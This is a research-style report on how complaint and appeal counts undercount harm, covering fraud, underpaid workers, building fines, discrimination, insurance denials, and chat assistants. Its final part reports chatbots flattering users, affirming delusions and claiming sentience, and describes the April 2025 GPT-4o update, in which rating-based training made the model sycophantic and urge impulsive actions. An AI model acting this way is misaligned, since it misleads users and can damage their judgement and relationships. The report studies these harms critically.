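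Complaint rates varied widely by type of fraud. About 20% of victims of debt-relief fraud complained to an agency or bureau, compared with less than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. People who still have their debts can tell that the service failed, while people who bought a weight-loss product may blame their own willpower if they don't lose weight and credit the product if they do. If the two frauds had equal numbers of victims, agencies would receive about 20 times as many complaints about debt relief, and ranking frauds by complaints alone would put it far above weight loss.

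More educated victims were more likely to complain. Latinos were less likely to complain than other groups, but the differences across racial and ethnic groups as a whole were not statistically significant. This may be consistent with Raval's findings, because Anderson compared groups on complaints to anyone, including the seller, while Raval studied complaints that reached his database. If minority victims complain to businesses about as often as others but complain to agencies less, both results would hold. So few victims complain to an agency that differences between groups in those complaints would be hard to detect even in a large survey.

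### Underpaid workers

Household surveys record what people earn, so they offer another way to count victims without relying on complaints, this time in employment law. The method goes back to David Weil and Amanda Pyles, who in 2005 compared the US industries that drew the most complaints about pay with those that broke the law most often. They found little overlap, according to *Wage Theft in a Recession* (Fine, Galvin and colleagues, 2021).

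Researchers at Rutgers and Northwestern have since repeated the exercise for several places. They use the Current Population Survey, for which the US government interviews about 60,000 households a month. They estimate each worker's hourly wage from reported pay and check whether it falls below the legal minimum. They then compare the estimated number of underpaid workers in each industry with the number of complaints the local enforcement agency received.

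*A Roadmap for Strategic Enforcement* (Galvin, Round and Fine) did this for San Francisco, *Minimum Wage Violations in New Jersey* (Galvin, Fine and Round, 2022) for New Jersey, and *Informing Strategic Enforcement Practices* (Barnes, Round and colleagues) for Oregon. The table gives the estimated number of violations per complaint, so a high number means that workers in that industry file few complaints relative to the number of violations. Three of the Oregon figures (food manufacturing, food services and construction) are calculated from the violation and complaint rates in the Oregon paper.

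| Industry | San Francisco, 2005–18 | New Jersey, 2009–19 | Oregon, 2010–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private households | 1,327 | 372 | 151 |
| Social assistance | 811 | 30 | 135 |
| Food manufacturing | 293 | 5 | 50 |
| Retail | 56 | 25 | 55 |
| Food services | 30 | 43 | 19 |
| Construction | 49 | 2 | 3 |

The "private households" industry covers people who work in other people's homes, mostly cleaners and child carers, though the Oregon figures leave out nannies. It is the only industry that had many violations and few complaints in all three places. In San Francisco, the survey suggests that about half of these workers earned less than the minimum wage. The other industries with many violations and few complaints were social assistance (which includes childcare centres and home care) and food manufacturing in San Francisco; hotels and recreation in New Jersey; and social assistance and retail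 in Oregon. Construction had few violations and many complaints in all three places.

Food manufacturing had 293 violations per complaint in San Francisco but five in New Jersey, so an overseer should not assume that an industry with few complaints per violation in one place will have few in another.

None of these comparisons can explain why workers in some industries file few complaints, but the workforces differ in suggestive ways. Galvin and colleagues estimate that household workers in New Jersey were 97% female and 51% non-citizens, and that none were unionised, while construction workers were 91% male and 26% unionised. Working alone may also matter, because people who work together can compare payslips and file together, while a cleaner in a private house usually has no colleagues. In Oregon, workers filed 51 wage claims against a single manufacturer between October and December 2019,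 and at least ten against each of 34 other employers over the whole period.

The Oregon ratio also makes domestic workers seem more likely to complain than they are. Barnes and colleagues estimate that an average of about 2,400 were underpaid at any one time, but the 16 complaints the state received arrived over 11 years. If the same 2,400 people were underpaid throughout, the filing rate was about 0.7%. If a different 2,400 were underpaid each year, there were about 26,400 victims and the rate was about 0.06%. The actual rate is presumably between the two. This mismatch affects the comparison between Oregon's industries less, because it applies to all of them.

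The survey reaches too few Hispanic people and undocumented immigrants, and its wage estimates include tips and overtime, which can hide an illegal basic wage. Both problems make the violation estimates too low. Other errors can make them too high, especially where real violations are rare. A bank employee who misreports her weekly pay may look underpaid when she isn't, so the 443 violations per complaint in San Francisco's finance industry may be due in large part to such errors. Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. For Oregon's private households, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 15% to 39% of workers, depending partly on which of the state's minimum wages applies.

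The complaint figures are also imperfect. Some workers in San Francisco complained to state or federal agencies instead, and the Oregon total includes claims about overtime. These flaws might explain a twofold difference between industries, but they could hardly explain the gap in Oregon, where there were 151 violations per complaint in private households and three in construction.

But one complaint can help many people. In the 2018–19 fiscal year, San Francisco's labour office resolved 278 cases and recovered money for 6,845 people, or about 25 workers per case, according to Galvin and colleagues. A restaurant worker who never complains may receive back pay because a colleague complained. Domestic workers are much less likely to benefit this way.

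Fine and colleagues give a good reason why most labour agencies still depend on complaints. A complaint comes with a witness who can describe the violation and how the employer hides it. An inspector who arrives without a complaint and finds falsified timesheets may be unable to prove a violation. But they also estimate that minimum-wage violations rose with unemployment between 2005 and 2013. Workers who fear for their jobs are probably less willing to complain in a recession, so complaints could stay flat or fall while violations increase.

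### Fines that follow complaints

In the examples so far, the person who complains is usually the person harmed. In building enforcement, a neighbour or stranger can report a house, and the owner pays the fine. Many complaints about a group's houses can therefore bring the group more punishment rather than more protection.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit of the New York City Department of Buildings’ Enforcement*, published in April 2025, covers one- and two-family houses. The auditors found that the department did not routinely inspect existing houses unless someone complained. In 2022 and 2023 it received 74,035 complaints about such houses, mostly anonymous calls to the city's 311 line, and attempted 71,954 inspections. It issued 13,466 violations, with $38.3 million in penalties.

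The auditors then listed the ten districts with the most houses owing at least $20,000. Seven had household incomes below the city's median. Black households were among the two largest ethnic groups in seven of the ten districts, Hispanic households in six, Asian households in four and white households in three. The auditors concluded that complaint-driven enforcement disproportionately affected poorer communities.

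This evidence is weaker than it sounds. If half of the city's districts had incomes below the median, a random selection of ten would include seven or more such districts about one time in six. The ranking is also based on the number of houses with large penalties, not their share of all houses. The department pointed out that the top-ranked district, in south-east Queens, has among the most small houses in the city. That district's median income was also only about 2% below the citywide figure.

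Large fines were concentrated in Black and Hispanic districts, but the districts with the most violations were ones where white and Asian households were the largest groups. The difference was largely due to missed hearings. Owners who did not appear accounted for 21% of violations but 63% of the penalty money, because the court imposes the maximum penalty when an owner misses a hearing. The concentration of large fines is therefore probably due as much to missed hearings and heavy penalties for illegally dividing a house into extra flats as to who attracts complaints.

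Housing advocates suspect that some complaints come from property developers, who hope that fines will force owners to sell. Neither New York City's Department of Buildings nor the auditors could check this, because the callers are anonymous. The department also could not say whether the districts with the most recorded violations had the most unsafe houses. Random inspections could show whether they did. But the department rejected recommendations to reconsider its reliance on complaints and to look at ways to track where they come from, according to the summary in the New York City Comptroller's *Department of Buildings’ Enforcement of Building Codes* (2025).

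Many of the fines were for real dangers. One house had 24 illegal single-room units and too few exits, which put the tenants at risk whatever the caller's motives. The worry about relying on anonymous complaints is that equally dangerous houses elsewhere may not be inspected because nobody reports them.

### Victims of discrimination in Europe

Discrimination is closer to the harm that many people fear from automated decisions. *Being Black in the EU* (2023), a survey by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, covers people of African descent in 13 EU countries. Only 9% of those who had experienced discrimination had reported it or complained to any organisation, according to a news report on the survey, Barlaman Today's *Nearly half of people with African roots in Europe face discrimination* (2023). Evangelical Focus, another outlet, gives a figure of 4% for reports to an equality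 body, a public office that deals with discrimination.

An earlier survey gave a higher figure. FRA's *Being Black in the EU* (2018) used answers that almost 6,000 people in 12 countries gave in 2016. Of those who felt racially discriminated against, 16% had reported the most recent incident, according to FRA's web page for the report. The two surveys asked different questions, so the figures do not show that reporting fell.

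The reasons people gave for staying silent in the later survey fit both explanations that Raval tested. Barlaman Today reports that 40% thought nothing would change, 36% considered the incident too trivial, 22% felt they could not prove it and 19% said it happens all the time. Only 29% of respondents knew of any organisation that supports victims of discrimination. Telling people where to go might help some of them, but it would not persuade those who think a complaint would achieve nothing.

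These surveys probably overstate the filing rate, because they count only discrimination that people noticed. If a landlord falsely tells a Black applicant that the flat has gone and she believes him, the survey will not count her as a victim. If half of all victims never realise what happened, the 9% who filed would be only 4.5% of all victims. Some respondents may also have been wrong to think they had experienced discrimination, which would have the opposite effect on the estimate.

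### What recurs and what applies to AI

In all of these fields, most victims never contact an authority. The filing rate was 4.8% for fraud in Anderson's surveys, 9% for discrimination in Europe, and below 1% for domestic workers in Oregon. The evidence mostly suggests that Hispanic people complain less. Residents of Hispanic areas file fewer complaints per fraud victim, Latino victims complained less in Anderson's surveys, and industries with few complaints tend to employ many immigrants. The evidence on Black Americans depends more on the measure, since residents of Black areas file more complaints per resident but fewer per victim.

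The evidence on age is harder to interpret. Raval found that areas with a median age of 55 file 50% more complaints per resident than areas with a median age of 25. But age had no clear effect on complaints per victim in his nine fraud cases, or on complaining in Anderson's surveys. If older victims are no more likely to complain, older areas would have to contain more victims per resident, but fraud surveys have found that older people are less likely to be victims. In Europe, older victims of discrimination reported it slightly more often than younger ones.

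Income does not predict complaints consistently either. In the fraud cases, doubling an area's median income raised complaints per victim by 31%. Complaints per resident rose with income only up to about $70,000 a year. Raval also describes two earlier studies of complaints per resident, one of mortgage complaints to the CFPB and one of complaints to the Better Business Bureau in Wisconsin, which contradict each other on income, age, education and ethnicity. The evidence on gender is also mixed. Women make up most of the workforce in the New Jersey industry where workers complain least, but among Europeans of African descent, women reported discrimination twice as often as men (12% compared with 6%).

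An overseer of an AI system should not correct complaint counts with a figure from another field, such as by assuming that Black applicants file 61% less often than others. That estimate describes areas in nine US fraud cases, and even there it varied from 18% to 88%. The error could be just as large for AI, though. Filing rates can easily differ between groups by a factor of two, and between types of harm by a factor of 20 or more, so complaint counts are weak evidence of which group an AI system harms most.

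Filing rates for automated decisions could well be lower than those for fraud. A fraud victim can find the charge on a bank statement, but a rejected job applicant usually has nothing comparable to check, and she is on her own, like the cleaner in a private house. A union or advice centre that collects rejections from many people could partly make up for these disadvantages.

AI systems can also act on complaints from third parties. If a platform automatically suspends accounts after enough users report them, people with hostile neighbours or rivals will face more suspensions than others who behave the same way. Reviewing a random sample of accounts would show whether the reported ones break the rules more often. The platform would also need to record who sends the reports, a step New York's buildings department declined to consider.

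Anderson found that fraud victims were about six times as likely to complain to the seller or manufacturer as to an agency or a Better Business Bureau. If people harmed by automated decisions behave similarly, the companies that use the software hold many more complaints than regulators do. A regulator that asked for those complaints would learn about more cases, though still only from people who knew something had gone wrong.

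## Health insurance denials: what appeals reveal and hide

US health insurers have to report some data on complaints, including how many refusals patients appeal and how many of those appeals succeed. Most refusals go unchallenged, even though patients avoid several of the obstacles that stop rejected job applicants from complaining. The insurer has to tell patients it has refused, they usually know that a doctor recommended the treatment, and the doctor's office can file the appeal for them.

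Insurers often reverse a denial when the patient appeals, but a federal random sample of denials suggests that far fewer are wrong than the reversal rate on appeal would imply. Still, so few patients appealed that uncorrected errors outnumbered corrected ones by almost four to one.

### From request to external review

Under prior authorisation, a patient's doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing a service, or the insurer won't pay for it. Insurers require it mainly for expensive care such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. If the insurer refuses, the patient can go without, pay for the care herself or appeal. A claim denial comes after treatment, when the insurer refuses to pay some or all of the bill.

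Much of the data concerns Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, which is government-run insurance for Americans over 65 and some disabled people. The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers a fixed amount per member, so refusing care can raise their profits. In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the health policy research group KFF estimates that 99% of members need prior authorisation for some services.

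A patient who disagrees with a refusal starts with an internal appeal, in which the insurer reconsiders its decision. If the insurer upholds the refusal, an independent reviewer may take the case. Medicare Advantage insurers must forward it automatically, while patients with other private insurance have to ask. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, a survey report from a health research foundation, explains that federal rules restrict this external review to refusals based on the insurer's judgement that the treatment is not medically necessary.

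That restriction excludes most denials. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers individual plans sold on the federal website HealthCare.gov. Medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons those insurers recorded for denying in-network claims, which come from doctors and hospitals under contract with the insurer.

### What is known about the algorithms

The appeal figures below do not separate automated refusals from human ones, so they are not error rates for AI. Software appears to play a growing part in these decisions. In *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), KFF found that large insurers typically answered a standard request within about a day in 2025, and suggested that AI and electronic systems were part of the reason. An insurer could automate only its approvals, however, so fast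 answers do not show that software refuses anybody. In January 2026, the government also began testing AI for prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, for selected services in six states.

Horný and Hoagland (2026) suggest in *Health Insurance Claim Denials* that automation may lead insurers to deny more borderline claims. Automation makes it cheaper both to review claims and to process appeals, so an insurer loses less when it issues a denial that it later has to overturn.

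The best-known dispute concerns naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that handles requests for care after a hospital stay. Its prediction tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need such care by comparing her with earlier patients. A class action filed in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealthcare used a flawed AI program to deny care to older patients. The suit could involve thousands of people in 21 states, according to *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023). UnitedHealth says the tool helps plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

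The central allegation is still unproven. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, reported in September in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the case had survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information. The article responded to social media posts about an AI with a "90% error rate". The complaint bases that figure on the share of appealed denials that were later reversed, so it is an overturn rate and covers only the patients who appealed.

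### Care after a hospital stay

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits federal health programmes, published similar figures in June 2026. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026) concerns requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy to people recovering from an illness, injury or operation. According to PALTmed (2026), a professional association for this kind of care, the report covers June 2024 and 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage.

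The insurers denied 12% of the requests, with rates at individual insurers ranging from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those. NaviHealth processed half of all requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers denied 11% of the requests they reviewed themselves, and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. These figures do not show that nH Predict was at fault, because the tool estimates how long a stay should last, and these patients were asking to begin one.

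Insurers denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. The insurers may have assumed that a nursing home could already provide enough care, so the gap doesn't prove they made more errors with these requests. HHS OIG recommended that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, find out the reasons for the gap. The agency did not clearly accept or reject the recommendation.

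The insurers' trade association, AHIP, objected that HHS OIG had disregarded the context of denials, including missing documents, as Becker's reported in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. This is a fair point about blame, since an insurer that approves a request after the hospital sends a missing page may have been correct to deny it on the evidence first available. The point matters less to a patient who never appeals, because she goes without care she was entitled to regardless of who was at fault.

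A companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two more intensive kinds of care. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities treat people recovering from conditions such as stroke, and long-term care hospitals treat people with several serious conditions. The table adds the denial and appeal rates from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last column is the product of the other three.

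| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Overturned denials per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 21 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 72 |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 84 |

Skilled-nursing denials had by far the highest overturn rate. But insurers refused so many requests for long-term care hospitals that patients who requested one were four times as likely as those who requested skilled nursing to get a denial that the insurer later reversed.

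### Appeals across all services

Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million prior-authorisation requests in 2024, according to KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed. The figures varied widely by company. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6% of denials and won about half the time, while CVS members appealed 19.9%.

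Appeals are much rarer on the marketplace. Insurers on HealthCare.gov denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and patients appealed 262,982 of them, or 0.3%. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials. At least 5,881 claims went on to external review.

Patients accept harmful denials less often than the 0.3% appeal rate suggests. An insurer may deny a claim because a hospital misspelled the patient's name. If the hospital files a new claim and gets paid, the first one still counts as denied. Administrative problems such as duplicate claims and missing information made up 25% of the recorded reasons for denial, and insurers listed another 36% only as "other".

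People report far more appeals when a survey asks about refusals they remember. In the Commonwealth Fund's 2025 survey of 4,589 privately insured adults under 65, 21% said an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor had recommended to them or a family member in the past year. About half of them had challenged the decision, some perhaps only by telephone. In a 2023 KFF survey, only one in ten insured adults who reported an insurance problem had filed a formal appeal, though many of those problems were not denials.

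### Who contests a denial

Many people who did not challenge a denial told the Commonwealth Fund they thought doing so would make no difference. Others doubted that they had a right to appeal or did not know whom to contact. External review is especially unfamiliar. In KFF's 2023 survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, 51% were unsure and 9% thought they had no such right. Marketplace members have to request the review themselves, but only 34% knew about the right, compared with 58% of people on Medicare.

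Income also affects who contests a denial. Horný, Hoagland and Olivia Yu studied 51,299 denied claims from privately insured adults between 2017 and 2019. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials*, a university news release, reports that people with household incomes below $50,000, or their doctors, were less likely to contest a denial than people with higher incomes, and slightly less likely to win when they did. Health Exec's *Patients making under $50K are less likely to have claim denials reversed* gives success rates of 48% for households below $50,000 and 52% for those above $100,000. Education made no difference to whether people contested a denial or won.

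Patients from racial and ethnic minorities contested fewer denials than white patients but won more often when they did. The researchers suggest that these patients may have faced more obstacles, such as doctors with fewer staff, and that some may have contested only denials that were "unequivocally wrong". If so, they won more often because of which denials they chose to contest, and insurers may have made no more mistakes on their claims than on other patients'.

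The claims were for preventive care and routine services whose prices patients can compare in advance, so the results may not hold for hospital stays. The data also do not show whether the patient or the doctor's office challenged the denial. If poorer patients tend to use clinics with few billing staff, that could explain much of the income gap, and telling patients about their rights would do little to close it.

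The groups that contest denials less often also receive more of them. In *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*, Hoagland, Yu and Horný (2024) studied 1.5 million people seeking preventive care and found higher denial rates among low-income and minority patients. Patients with no education beyond high school also had more denials, although education made no difference to whether people contested them. According to UMass Amherst, low-income patients were 43% more likely than high-income patients to have a preventive care claim denied. Group B in the hypothetical agency likewise had a higher harm rate and a lower filing rate.

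In a survey of 1,340 US adults, Yaver's *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024) also found that less affluent people were less likely to appeal. *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It*, a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, puts the difference at three percentage points for every $25,000 of household income. Someone with a household income of $25,000 was therefore nine points less likely to appeal than someone with a household income of $100,000.

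People who underestimated the chance of winning were also less likely to appeal. Among people who appealed, those in worse health won less often, as did Black patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The claims data showed a different result for minority patients, but those data covered only private insurance.

### From overturned appeals to unappealed denials

HHS OIG concluded from the 95% overturn rate for skilled nursing that insurers had initially denied some patients necessary care, and wrote that the rate raises concerns about the denials nobody appealed. Estimating how many of those unappealed denials were wrong requires an assumption about them.

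Out of every 1,000 skilled-nursing denials, patients appeal 180, and insurers overturn 171 and uphold nine. If every reversal corrects an error and every upheld denial is right, at least 171 of the 1,000 denials (17%) are wrong. Nothing is known about the 820 that patients don't appeal, so as many as 991 (99%) could be wrong. In general, if people appeal a share *a* of denials and insurers overturn a share *o* of the appeals, the error rate lies between *a* × *o* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *o*).

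| Denials | Overturn rate | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2024 | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |

For the three kinds of care, overturn rates range from 36% to 95%, but the lowest possible error rates are all between 13% and 17%. Denials of long-term hospital care could be wrong more often than denials of skilled nursing, even though their overturn rate is much lower.

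Even these wide ranges assume that a reversal proves the denial was wrong. KFF points to insurers' incentives as another possible reason for reversals, besides documents that arrive late. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial and the independent reviewer disagrees, that counts against the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to reverse the denial itself. The lowest possible rate falls if some reversals did not correct an error, and the highest possible rate rises if some upheld denials were wrong.

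New federal reporting rules will not narrow the ranges much. Insurers in several programmes had to publish their overturn rates for 2025 by the end of March 2026. For the largest insurers, KFF calculated average rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43% on the marketplace. But the rules do not require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate *a* from these reports. An insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

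An appeal takes effort, so patients and doctors probably pick their strongest cases, which would make unappealed denials less likely to be wrong than appealed ones. But some people with valid cases don't appeal because they have low incomes or don't know they have the right to. Finding out which effect is larger requires reviewing denials that nobody appealed.

### A random sample from 2019

HHS OIG has once sampled denials for a broad range of services, whether or not anyone had appealed them. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) covers a random sample of 250 of the 12,452 prior-authorisation denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued from 1 to 7 June 2019, minus three that did not qualify. These insurers had nearly 80% of the programme's members. HHS OIG sampled a smaller fraction of denials from the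 insurers that issued the most, and weighted the results to correct for this.

Experts in medical coding and billing checked each case against Medicare's coverage rules. If the case depended on medical need, a physician read the records, and HHS OIG counted the service as necessary only if a panel of three physicians agreed.

An estimated 13.3% of the denials (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%) were for requests that met the rules. That comes to 1,631 denials in one week. Three months later, insurers had reversed about 343 of them, leaving about 1,288, or 79%, in place.

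Insurers reversed every appealed denial in the sample that met the coverage rules, so the filing rate was at most about 21% (343 out of 1,631). That is well above the 4.8% of fraud victims who complained to an agency or a Better Business Bureau in Anderson's surveys, perhaps because doctors can appeal on a patient's behalf. It is still far too low for appeals to correct most errors.

The sample can also be used to test whether the overturn rate on appeal reflects the error rate among all denials. According to KFF, patients appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2019, and insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials they appealed. Anyone who assumed that the other denials were wrong equally often would have overestimated the error rate about sixfold. The true error rate was near the bottom of the possible range of 6% to about 98%.

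Many reversals may not have corrected errors. KFF's figures imply that insurers overturned at least 6% of all denials in 2019, but in HHS OIG's study, only 2.8% of denials were later reversed and involved requests that met the coverage rules. Taken at face value, this means that fewer than half of the reversals corrected a denial that HHS OIG's reviewers would have called wrong. The comparison is rough because KFF's data cover a whole year and more insurers. Sampling error alone means the share could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all.

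HHS OIG measured whether traditional Medicare would probably have covered the denied services. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare's rules contained no such limit, and the physicians concluded that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. Some of these denials may still have been lawful, because Medicare let insurers use additional clinical criteria and had not clearly explained which ones were too strict.

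One denial in HHS OIG's parallel sample of denied payments came from a software error. The insurer's system had picked the wrong taxpayer number for an in-network physical therapy provider and so treated it as out-of-network. The insurer found the error only when HHS OIG asked for the file, and then reported that it might have affected 163 other payment requests. This was an ordinary programming error, but a faulty AI system could repeat a mistake across many cases in the same way.

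### From 2019 to 2024

Medicare Advantage patients did not appeal about 3.6 million denials in 2024. If 13% of those requests met the coverage rules, insurers wrongly refused about 470,000 of them, more than the roughly 380,000 denials they overturned on appeal. The 470,000 is only an illustration, because 13% is the average for all denials, including appealed ones. Excluding those lowers the rate to about 11%, or some 410,000 wrongful refusals. Using the confidence interval for the 13% estimate gives a range of about 320,000 to 700,000.

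The error rate may also have changed since 2019. Insurers often erred by applying stricter clinical criteria than Medicare's, and since 2024 federal rules have barred them from making coverage more restrictive than in traditional Medicare. Patients also appeal a larger share of denials than they did then, so fewer wrongful denials may go uncorrected. But insurers denied 7.7% of requests in 2024, up from 5% in 2018, and nobody knows how many of the additional denials are justified. New software could also have raised or lowered the error rate.

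The rate of mistaken denials probably differs between services too. Insurers reversed 17% of all skilled-nursing denials in June 2024, which is more than the 13% of denials that were mistaken in the 2019 sample. Either insurers made mistakes more often in these cases than in the average 2019 case, or some of the reversals did not correct a mistake. The 2019 sample included too few denials of any one service to settle this, but a random sample of skilled-nursing denials could.

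## Chat assistants: harms that users do not recognise or report

Unlike a patient whose insurer refuses a treatment, someone who gets harmful advice from a chat assistant may not know that anything has gone wrong, because the answer sounds helpful and is often the one she hoped for. She has no decision to appeal, and any feedback she gives the provider may well be praise.

### What providers hear from users

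Most chat assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath their replies. Providers also receive written reports, support tickets and occasionally lawsuits. A thumbs-down is about the easiest complaint to make, since it takes one click, but people rarely give one. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied about 36,000 exchanges between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant, and found that the developers had rated 0.6% of them.

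The researchers also used a language model to judge the mood of each message that followed a reply. About 2,900 messages sounded pleased or annoyed, mostly annoyed, but only 32 of those cases, about 1%, also had a rating. Most of these developers seem to have noticed a problem but almost never clicked the button to report it. Users of a consumer chatbot may behave differently, and the mood labels disagreed with human judges about a quarter of the time.

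Many harms from chat assistants are harder for users to notice than code that doesn't run. A user who believes wrong advice about a medicine has no reason to report it, and if she gets worse, she may blame the illness. Users can become dependent on an assistant over months without any single reply seeming to deserve a thumbs-down. They may not report flattery because they enjoy it, and a person with a delusion may take the assistant's agreement as proof that she is right.

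Psychosis can also leave someone too unwell to report anything. At one large medical centre, 61% of cases of "AI psychosis", an informal term for psychotic symptoms linked to chatbot use, involved people in their first episode (Dolan, 2026, *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*). These patients have no earlier episode to help them recognise the symptoms, so a relative may notice first. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm, some first-hand and some from other people, and identifies delusions in 102.

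Outside researchers mostly depend on people who come forward. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Ong, 2026) examined the logs of people who had experienced delusions linked to chatbots. The chatbots often affirmed what users wrote and claimed to be sentient, and conversations tended to run much longer after a message expressing romantic interest or friendship. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from similar logs, acknowledges that its results may be skewed towards the harms these users experienced. People who still believe what a chatbot told them are unlikely to donate their logs to a study of delusions.

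Lawsuits can reveal far more detail than ratings, but only about cases where someone has linked a serious harm to the chatbot and found a lawyer. A court has combined mental-health cases about ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, and ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, expects more cases.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Providers can also use ratings to train their models, and a misleading rating then does more damage than a missing complaint. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

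This was a reasonable idea because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong.

Most of the checks before launch looked good. OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour showed no problems, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the update.

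OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

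OpenAI was watching user feedback among other signals that weekend, so feedback may have helped expose the problem as well as cause it. But this was a sudden change to a product with 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the episode. If a model became more agreeable in small steps over a year, users would have no sudden contrast to react to. It is also unclear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had changed the model's use of memory and recent data at the same time and gave only an early assessment of the causes.

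OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after some paying customers complained. According to OpenAI (2026), they wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company then announced that it would retire the model for good on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were again protesting, partly because they found its replacement cold. People can reasonably want a warm assistant, and the version they were defending was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April 2025. Even so, a provider that simply followed its complaints would have kept the more agreeable model.

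### Why harmful replies can get good ratings

Experiments have found the same preference for agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than other replies and trusted the sycophantic model more. Yet discussing a personal conflict with it made them more confident they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

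Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people would reward accuracy. They gave one model four sets of instructions and measured how well each version kept to the truth when a user kept pressing it to change its answer. The version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

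The researchers then recruited 398 people to use one of the versions, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. They had little chance to catch factual errors, because they were discussing matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, or polishing their own writing. This makes the experiment a limited test of whether people value truth, but in much everyday use, too, people can judge an assistant's manner more easily than its accuracy.

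Dependence is even less likely to show up in ratings. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, one of them three weeks long, with 3,075 participants. Over those three weeks, users of a sycophantic assistant became nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and less satisfied with their real-life social contact. When participants could choose a style of assistant, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood. Ratings of the assistant's replies could not have shown the drop in satisfaction, because it concerned users' contact with other people.

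### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

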